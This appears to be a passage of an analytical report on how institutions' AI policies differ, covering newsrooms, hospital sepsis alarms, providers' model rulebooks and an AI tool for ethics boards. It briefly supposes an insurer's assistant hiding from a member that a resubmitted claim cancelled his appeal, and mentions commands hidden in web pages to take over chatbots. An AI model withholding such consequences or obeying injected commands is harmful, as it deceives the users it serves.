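The policies are most similar in the general duties they set. All ten newsrooms require human oversight, and all or nearly all require labels on AI-generated content (the figure is ten in the paper's text, but its table omits the Dutch news agency ANP). Nine of the universities address privacy, nine warn about factual errors, and eight cover whether people should declare their use of AI.

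Institutions' rules differ more on particular uses of AI. ANP and the German magazine Der Spiegel let AI write articles under human supervision, while the Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung say that only people write their articles. ETH Zurich forbids fully automated grading, but three other universities list assessment among their suggested uses of AI. An ETH student can therefore expect a person to have some part in the grade, while a student elsewhere may have to ask whether a person is involved.

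The law explains some differences between AI rules in education and news. The European Union's AI Act treats education as a high-risk area and imposes strict duties there, but it does not treat news as high-risk.

### The Financial Times and Der Spiegel

The Financial Times and Der Spiegel make a useful pair because both are large European news publishers and both depend on readers' trust. The table follows Kaffee and colleagues' reading of their policies:

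| Protection | Financial Times | Der Spiegel |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI output | Required | Required, with editorial approval |
| Label on AI-generated content | Required | Required |
| Articles written only by people | Yes | No |
| Ban on photorealistic AI images | Yes | No |
| Rule on entering sensitive data | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Attention to factual errors | Warning | Warning |
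| Attention to bias | Warning | Not mentioned |
| Staff training in AI | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Record of AI use | Internal register | Yes, partly to share experience |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Financial Times puts tighter limits on what AI may produce, while Der Spiegel puts tighter limits on what journalists may enter into it. Neither policy is stricter overall. A single strictness score would hide this difference, because the two sets of limits protect different people.

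Readers benefit from the limits on output. Someone who reads both publications may find AI-written articles in only one of them, for reasons unrelated to the reader. Der Spiegel can reply that an editor has approved the article and that a label lets readers judge it for themselves. This seems a reasonable disagreement about how much a human author matters. The case for allowing photorealistic AI images is weaker, because a reader who misses the label may believe the event shown really happened.

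The rule on sensitive data protects sources. If an accountant leaked the same documents to Der Spiegel and the Financial Times, exposure would be equally dangerous at either publication, but only Der Spiegel's AI policy includes instructions for journalists on keeping the accountant's details out of a chatbot. The Financial Times may well protect sources under its other editorial rules or under privacy law, so a blank in the table doesn't prove that the protection is missing.

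### Why one sepsis alarm works differently in different hospitals

Hospitals have a stronger reason than newsrooms to set different AI rules from one another, because a medical model can perform well on one hospital's patients and badly on another's. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alarm.

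Researchers often judge such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but Andrew Wong and colleagues found 0.63 when they tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alarms were correct.

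*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an overall figure of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single study, where the model's results ranged from 0.54 (almost useless) to 0.72 (moderately helpful). But Epic's index for spotting patients who are getting worse averaged 0.79, close to the company's own figure of 0.80.

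Part of the reason is that sepsis is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose an alarm catches 60 percent of sepsis cases at every hospital and wrongly sounds for 10 percent of other patients. At a hospital where 64 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it catches about 38 of them and raises about 94 false alarms, so 29 percent of alarms are correct. At a hospital where 18 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it catches about 11 and raises about 98 false alarms, so only 10 percent are correct and nurses have much more reason to start ignoring the alarm.

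The original model's score could also depend partly on how quickly a hospital's doctors had begun treating a suspected infection, because the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that a hospital can tune on its own past patients. In Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, four health systems tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits, after each had tuned it:

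| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at all four. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one. A patient's chance of a timely warning may therefore depend on whether the hospital has updated its software.

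The alarm scores are the clearest AI example of a responsive difference. If a regulator made every hospital sound the alarm at a score of 37, Emory would catch 60 percent of its sepsis cases, but Michigan would catch fewer, because it needed a score of 14 to catch that many. The same setting would therefore protect patients unequally. Requiring every hospital to catch at least 60 percent of cases would treat patients more equally, but each hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find the right setting.

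### Which hospitals test their models

According to the University of Minnesota, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in January 2025 that about 65 percent of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 percent tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 percent tested them for bias, meaning more mistakes about some groups than others. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

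The federal health technology office, ONC, repeated the analysis with the 2024 survey. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* gives the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models on local data:

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
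| Members of a health system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

Testing became more common overall but barely changed at independent hospitals, so the gap in accuracy testing between them and other hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points. The figures come from the person at each hospital who knew most about its technology, and only about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Few respondents said their hospital tested nothing, while far more didn't know whether it tested for accuracy (15 percent) or bias (21 percent).

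Independent hospitals also use predictive AI much less than system members do (37 percent compared with 86 percent). Multiplying the figures gives about 22 percent of all independent hospitals and 21 percent of all system hospitals that used predictive AI without being able to say that they had tested most of it for accuracy. The shares are similar because lower use at independent hospitals roughly offsets their lack of testing. That doesn't help a patient at an independent hospital that does use a sepsis alarm, because the hospital is much less likely than a system member to have tested it.

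The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals don't test, including cost, a lack of technical skill, and the belief that nobody requires it. These reasons explain the difference, but patients at hospitals that don't test need a working alarm just as much. Unequal capacity to test is therefore the best AI example of an arbitrary difference. A hospital that can't test an alarm could at least warn its nurses that nobody has checked it there.

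More staff wouldn't fully solve the problem, because small hospitals also have too few cases to measure precisely how well an alarm works. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year, 30 of them with sepsis, and the alarm catches 18. That is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. Michigan had 1,345 cases and could narrow the range to 57 to 62 percent. A small hospital would have to combine its results with those of similar hospitals, as members of a large system can already do.

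### Hospitals that adopted generative AI before they tested

Hospitals have since moved quickly into generative AI, which writes messages and answers questions. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals used it within their records systems in 2024. Among these early adopters, about 47 percent of those that also used predictive models, an older form of AI, consistently tested them for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after launch. About 23 percent did none of the three consistently.

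A hospital that never tested its sepsis alarm might still test its chatbot carefully, perhaps because patients would see the chatbot's mistakes. But it would have to learn how to test one, and methods for testing generative AI are less settled than those for sepsis alarms.

The latest update, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), reports that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, including tools outside the records system. About 32 percent had a chatbot for patients, and 42 percent used AI to write messages in their patient portals. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested the tools they adopted.

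Most hospitals that used AI for portal messages relied solely on their records vendor, while 83 percent of hospitals with a patient chatbot got it entirely from other sources. Hospitals that share a records vendor may therefore send similar messages but run different chatbots.

### Guidance that each hospital can interpret

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025), which sets standards for American health care organizations, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI. They hoped to bring common AI practices to more than 80 percent of the country's health care organizations. Their first guidance, released in September, recommended local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*.

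The guidance isn't binding, and HIT Consultant (2025) reports that each organization can interpret its recommendations flexibly and fit them into its existing processes. That flexibility makes sense for setting the score that triggers an alarm, but less sense for deciding whether to test the alarm at all. One hospital might test the model on a year of its own records, while another accepts the vendor's results from similar patients as close enough.

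The Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification in June 2026. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* quotes the commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, on the "fast-growing need for universal standards". But Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that the program assesses how an organization governs AI and does not certify individual products or uses. Two certified hospitals could therefore have sepsis alarms of very different quality.

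Boards that review AI can differ widely in how they decide and how much power they have. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Four worked in health care, all at organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms. One board decided by majority vote, one needed unanimity, one left the decision to its co-chairs, and one had no power to decide. If a single member thought a chatbot was dangerous, the board that needed unanimity would have to stop it, while the board with no power to decide could only advise. The sample is tiny and dates from 2023.

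Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certification. It tells patients that they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. This protects patients less than a label does, unless staff also raise the subject, because patients have to suspect that AI is involved before they ask. The summary at the top of the health system's announcement is labeled "AI generated."

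### Checking what people receive

Apart from the sepsis studies, nearly all of this evidence consists of policy texts and managers' answers. The sepsis studies measured whether the model gave the right patients high scores, which doesn't establish that anyone treated them sooner. At the four health systems, correct alarms typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, but an early alarm helps a patient only if someone acts on it.

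A written rule can also exist without a working process behind it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a university whose policy required staff to have even free AI products reviewed. Lavinda asked permission to use a research workspace for 25 people and received an automatic ticket, but no decision during the 18-day study. Someone who had read only the policy would have concluded that the university reviews AI tools. This is one researcher's account of one request over a short period.

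Researchers could list a few protections, note which institutions promise each one, and test whether people receive it. With a hospital's permission, volunteers could send a question through its patient portal and check whether the reply includes a notice about AI use. At the Financial Times, an auditor could pick 100 entries from the internal register of AI use and check whether the published articles have AI labels. For a sepsis alarm, researchers could measure the time from the alarm to the first treatment.

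Suppose the hospital test produced these invented results:

| | Reply carried a notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that promise a notice | 70% | 30% |
| Hospitals that make no such promise | 50% | 50% |

Thirty percent of the hospitals in the first group would have broken their promise to protect patients, and half of those in the second would have protected patients without promising to. Someone who compared only the policies would have expected every hospital in the first group to protect patients and might have assumed that almost none in the second would. Researchers would need to send one message to each of about 93 hospitals per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 70 and 50 percent. Sending each hospital several messages, some at night, would also show whether patients at the same hospital get different treatment.

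Even then, the promise might not cause the difference, since a hospital that writes careful policies may also hire careful staff. Researchers could separate the two effects by staggering the rule's introduction, as with the handover to a central body.

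## What happens when an institution customizes the model itself

A hospital that has promised to tell patients about AI can give its chatbot a rule to notify them at any hour, instead of relying on staff to do it. This works only if the provider lets the hospital set the rule and the model follows it reliably.

### Four ways to put a rule into a chatbot

Suppose Eastgate wants its chatbot to tell patients whenever no clinician has read an answer. The easiest method is a standing instruction, which the hospital's software adds to the start of every conversation. An engineer can write one in an afternoon and change it the next day. Patients don't normally see the instruction, so they can't tell when the chatbot fails to follow it.

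The hospital can also let the model search the hospital's documents, a method called retrieval. *Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) explains that software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content, then uses those numbers to find passages relevant to the task. Staff can update the chatbot by replacing a document. But a rule affects the answer only if the search finds it. A question about ibuprofen will probably bring up the hospital's page on painkillers but not its page on labelling messages, because the question doesn't mention labels. Retrieval is therefore better for facts than for duties that apply to every message.

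Fine-tuning trains a model further on a specialized set of examples, adjusting some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Eastgate could fine-tune its model on thousands of answers that include the notice, but the model would also pick up whatever else those answers have in common. If Eastgate's doctors always ask about kidneys and St Brendan's doctors rarely do, training each chatbot on its own hospital's past replies would build that difference into the weights, where nobody could find it by reading the chatbot's instructions.

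Finally, the hospital can run a filter, which is separate software that checks each message before the patient sees it. This is probably the best method for Eastgate's notice. The hospital's records show which messages a nurse approved, so ordinary software can add the notice to the rest. Filters do worse when a rule depends on meaning. For example, a filter that blocks every message naming a drug would also block a warning not to take it.

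### Whose instructions come first

A hospital's rules can conflict with the provider's rules or with what the patient asks for. OpenAI settles such conflicts in its Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Institutions that build on OpenAI's models count as "developers". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level:

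| Level | Who writes the instructions | Can the institution override them? | Can the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No | No |
| System | OpenAI | No | No |
| Developer | The institution, plus some OpenAI defaults | Yes | No |
| User | The user, plus some OpenAI defaults | Yes | Yes |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Yes, even by implication | Yes, even by implication |

Users can change the defaults in the last two rows only where the institution has left them alone.

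OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

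Where a hospital puts a rule can matter as much as its wording. Under the 2025 text, anything the model retrieves with a tool has no authority by default. If Eastgate's labelling policy is in a document that the chatbot looks up, the model should treat the policy as information, not as a command. Eastgate would need a standing instruction that tells the model to follow the policies it retrieves. The default is meant to stop strangers from taking over a chatbot by hiding commands in a web page. But a hospital that doesn't know about it could upload all its AI principles without changing how its chatbot behaves.

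The 2026 text adds rules on what the model may infer from earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A patient who always asks for short answers should therefore still get Eastgate's notice, but the rule also protects a bad instruction from St Brendan's.

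OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. This may give institutions more freedom, because they can explicitly override user-level defaults. For example, if an insurer's assistant resubmits a claim and this cancels the member's pending appeal, the insurer could perhaps now instruct the assistant not to mention the cancellation. OpenAI's other rules, such as those on honesty, might still prevent this. An AI system that helped Mowshowitz with the comparison judged that the change made no practical difference, but it based this on what users, rather than institutions, could already do.

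OpenAI justifies giving developers so much latitude by saying that those who restrict their users too heavily "will be less competitive in an open market". That is plausible for a recipe app but much less so for a hospital or an insurer, because hardly anyone chooses those for their chatbots, and many Americans get the insurer their employer picked. OpenAI adds that people can always use its own products instead, but they will do that only if they suspect the insurer's assistant has left something out.

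### A question about chest pain in a billing chat

Suppose a health insurer offers its members a billing assistant built on OpenAI's model. The insurer has instructed it to answer questions about bills and coverage and to give no medical advice. A man writes that he paid $900 last week for an emergency visit for chest pain. The pain is back, and he asks whether a second visit would cost the same.

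"Yes, $900" would be accurate, answer his question, and stay within the insurer's instruction, but it might lead a man having a heart attack to stay home.

The provider's root-level rules come first. They are mostly prohibitions, and in the 2025 text they cover behavior that could cause direct physical harm. They would clearly stop the model from telling the man that his pain is nothing to worry about. It is less clear that prohibitions require the model to send him to a hospital, since an answer that gives just the price harms him only by omission. Mowshowitz also found that the new text's explanation of the purpose of root rules puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law.

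OpenAI wants models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. An insurer that bans medical advice presumably doesn't want an assistant that diagnoses rashes, but it is unlikely to want its members to die because the assistant didn't tell them to call an ambulance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec was revised partly because models need good judgment in situations that "their instructions don't explicitly address". On this reading, the assistant can tell the man to call emergency services without disobeying the insurer.

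The man asked about money, but under the revised Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences. A good answer would tell him to get emergency help now and then deal with the $900.

The assistant reaches this answer by guessing what the insurer meant, which works only while the insurer's intent can be read charitably. Suppose its lawyers, worried about liability, add the line "Never discuss symptoms or emergencies. Refer members to the website." The insurer's intent is now explicit, so whether the man gets a warning depends on whether the provider has reserved that protection for users.

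The man's message is also easy in one respect, because nobody could mistake it for a joke. He could have written "my chest has been tight ever since I opened this bill" instead. A model that treated every such message as an emergency would annoy many people, but if it ignored them all, it would eventually miss a heart attack. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

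### Protections an institution cannot remove

OpenAI has a short list of "red-line principles" for every use of its models. It will not allow the models to be used to facilitate severe harms such as terrorism, child abuse or mass surveillance, or for targeted or large-scale manipulation and exclusion. It also commits to protecting people's privacy. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in October 2026.

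Three further commitments apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. One is that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". OpenAI encourages developers, and organizations that run ChatGPT for their own members, to honor these commitments too. Subject to its usage policies, it doesn't require them to, because honoring the commitments "may not make sense in all cases". So OpenAI's promise of safety information covers the man with chest pain if he asks ChatGPT, but not if he asks his insurer's assistant.

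The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses the same problem. It lets operators, Anthropic's term for its customers, restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also refuse to take part in illegal action against users, such as unauthorized collection of their data, or to demean them in ways they wouldn't want.

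The two companies' lists overlap on privacy and manipulation but differ most on the protection the man needs. The line the insurer's lawyers added would not remove the warning under Anthropic's text. It might under OpenAI's red lines, but the rest of the Spec contains many more specific rules, and OpenAI's model could well warn him anyway. Anthropic's list also describes specific actions for the model, so an institution testing its chatbot could turn most of the list into test questions in an afternoon. OpenAI's commitment to "safeguarding individuals' privacy" leaves open what would count as breaking it.

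According to Mowshowitz, the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Rules should make a model's behavior easier to predict, and judgment may work better for a joke about a bill. But the protections just described are the most rule-like part of the constitution, probably because a user in danger can't wait to find out what the operator intended.

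In effect, each provider sets minimum protections for all the institutions that use its models. This makes protections more alike at hospitals with the same provider, but if Eastgate buys from one company and St Brendan's from another, their patients get different minimums. The hospitals might have chosen their providers on price, which is unrelated to what their patients need.

Neither list would do much to protect the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, because neither requires a nurse to review answers or requires the chatbot to say, without being asked, that no nurse has. Under Anthropic's rule, St Brendan's chatbot could not claim to be human if she sincerely asked, but she would have to think of asking. A provider could not easily add the missing protection, because only the hospital knows whether a nurse is reading the drafts. The model often has no information about what happens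 to its answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside a developer's application can't determine how its output relates to what the end user sees.

### Testing the whole product

A provider's rules govern the model but not the software around it, which the insurer controls. If the insurer runs a filter that blocks medical content, the filter could delete even a perfect warning from the model before the man saw it. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. For both reasons, a tester should type the message into the finished product and read the reply.

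To find out which layer causes a failure, a tester could send the man's message to one model with no standing instruction, with the ban on medical advice, and with the lawyers' ban on mentioning emergencies. Running each version with and without the filter makes six combinations. If the warning disappeared only under the lawyers' instruction, the insurer's wording would be the cause. If it disappeared whenever the filter was on, rewriting the instruction would not help. Repeating the test with a second provider's model would show how much protection depends on the provider.

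The tester would need to send the message many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Even if the warning appeared in all of 300 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 percent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. If an insurer's assistant hears from 1,000 members with chest pain a year, that could mean ten of them get no warning.

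### A model trained on one board's decisions

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that an ethics review board use a language model trained partly on the board's past decisions. The model would screen applications for missing documents, suggest a level of review, draft a preliminary report and answer members' questions during meetings. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

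The proposed model would be trained in two stages. General training would cover law, regulations, good practice and the research literature on ethics review, producing a model that any board could use. Institutional training would then add one board's policies, processes and past decisions, so that the model reflected that institution's values as well as its procedures. The board would also let the model retrieve past decisions and current policies. A board worried about confidentiality could run a smaller open model on its own servers.

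Customizing the model directly answers the complaint that software ignores local context. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that an acceptable risk or a suitable consent process may differ with the culture, education and income of the people in a study. They claim that a model with access to local information "largely addresses" the concern, and that a board could simply add any missing fact. That works for facts somebody has written down, but a board that knows which hospital takes only private patients may never have recorded this in its minutes, and it can't add the fact to the database until it notices that it matters.

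The proposal's most relevant feature is the consistency check. Before the board issues a decision, the model compares it with the board's precedents, its policies, and guidance from expert committees. If the model finds a deviation, it prompts the board to justify the decision or reconsider. Suppose a board has accepted opt-out consent in four low-risk trials with newborn babies and is about to reject it in a fifth. The model would point out the earlier four. The board might then explain that parents in this trial will have plenty of time to decide, or realize that the member who usually argues for opt-out consent is absent.

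The check puts the burden of proof on change. A board that wants to stop waiving consent must explain why, but a board that repeats an old mistake may get no warning unless the mistake also conflicts with a policy or expert guidance. Joel Seah, one of the paper's authors, partly addresses this problem in an interview, SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB*. Seah prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent" because boards should be free to depart from earlier decisions for good reasons and to disregard mistaken ones. Seah also wants boards to audit their stored decisions for bias and flag any biased ones they keep. Audits would help, but the people who made the decisions may not be the best at spotting what was wrong with them.

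### Steadier boards that still disagree

Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede that their tool, which uses language models for screening and risk assessment, "may not create uniformity across IRBs". The risks of social and behavioral research, such as damage to someone's reputation, are often subjective, so different boards can be expected to judge them differently. The tool might still make one board's judgments more consistent over time.

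Suppose the lasting differences between boards and the variation within each board both have a variance of 1, all the boards are reviewing the same protocol, and the tool halves the variation within boards:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between boards | 1 | 1 |
| Variance within boards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 2 | 1.5 |
| Boards' share of the total | 50% | 67% |
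| Typical gap between two reviews by one board | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Typical gap between reviews by two boards | 2.00 | 1.73 |

A researcher who returns to the same board would notice a clear improvement, since the typical gap (the square root of the average squared difference) shrinks by 29 percent. Participants at two different hospitals would benefit less, because the gap between their boards shrinks by 13 percent.

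For some participants the inequality would grow. Suppose a board refuses a protocol whenever the board's strictness score is above zero, and scores follow a bell curve that averages 1 for a strict board and −1 for a lenient one. Without the tool, the strict board refuses 84 percent of the time and the lenient board 16 percent. With the tool, the figures are 92 and 8 percent. Each board has become more consistent with its own habits, so the decision depends more on which board reviews the study.

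Institutional training tends to preserve these habits because chance variation mostly cancels out over many decisions. If a model learns from 100 comparable decisions that each have an occasion variance of 1, the variance of their average is 0.01. A member's absence one afternoon therefore barely affects what the model learns, but a board's lasting reluctance to waive consent affects it fully. Some of that reluctance may be a considered view worth keeping, and some may be left over from a federal audit twenty years ago, but the model learns both in the same way.

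Boards would need to see one another's decisions to become more consistent. Seah suggests a national database of anonymized decision summaries, which could help boards agree on reasonable protections for each type of study. If this moved every board 30 percent of the way toward the average, the variance between boards would fall to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With the halved variation within boards, the total would be 0.99, about half of what it was without either measure. But the average could be wrong, and a shared database would then spread its errors to every board. Seah also warns that a decision that looks too cautious to outsiders may make sense given the institution's history or community.

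### Poorer countries and reviewer shopping

Seah is also the first author of a later paper on low- and middle-income countries, a reply to one by Moodley and colleagues. The reply's full title, which SPIRIT quotes, presents Chat-IRB as an opportunity to build capacity for ethics review there and as protection against IRB shopping and "ethics dumping". Ethics dumping means taking research to a poorer country because a richer one would not allow it.

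A committee with few trained members might not notice that a sponsor has left out its animal studies, but a model with good general training could point out the omission within minutes. If the committee in every country used such a model, a sponsor would have a harder time finding a committee that didn't ask about the missing studies.

But this protection comes only from the general training. Institutional training could undo it, because a lenient board's past decisions would teach the model that leniency is normal. Coast approved GAO's invented surgical product, and a model trained on a long record of similar approvals might have classified that decision as consistent with precedent. A lenient board that decides more consistently is also more useful to a company looking for one, since the company can be surer of approval. In the example above, the chance of a refusal at the lenient board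 fell from 16 to 8 percent.

New committees would face the opposite problem because they have few past decisions for a model to learn from. Their models would depend almost entirely on general training. If most of that training material came from rich countries, a model could be good at finding gaps in a protocol but poor at recognizing harms like those the Havasupai suffered, where the signed consent form looked adequate.

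Boards with little expertise have the most to gain from the tool but are the least able to check it. Seah suggests that a board without expertise in ethics might be justified in deferring somewhat to an accurate and reliable model, and doubts that a brief training course provides that expertise. But Seah also asks what happens if the people using the model can't evaluate its reasoning. Seah does not think boards should treat a model's displayed reasoning as a solution to its lack of transparency until someone has validated tools built for ethics review.

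### What a pilot should measure

The evidence for these tools is thin. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study that gave four general-purpose language models seven case studies. Every model identified several ethical issues in each case, but the study found key omissions and concluded that people must remain in charge. Those models are old, and current ones would probably miss less. But the study tested general models, so it doesn't show what training on a board's own decisions adds. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies to test this.

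Their plan for checking the model after launch has a weakness that a pilot should avoid. They would regularly compare the model's recommendations with the board's final decisions and retrain it on the differences. Suppose the model makes a mistake in 20 of 100 reviews. A careful board corrects 15 of the mistakes, and a board that has come to trust the model corrects five. If the boards change nothing else, the model's agreement rate is 85 percent with the careful board and 95 percent with the trusting one. The model would look better where people checked it less, and it would get fewer corrections to learn from.

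A pilot could avoid this by having members record their own decisions on some applications before seeing the model's. It should also include several boards and have them review some of the same protocols, including a few with a known danger. If the pilot followed a single board and measured only how closely new decisions matched old ones, a board that had become consistently wrong would count as a success.
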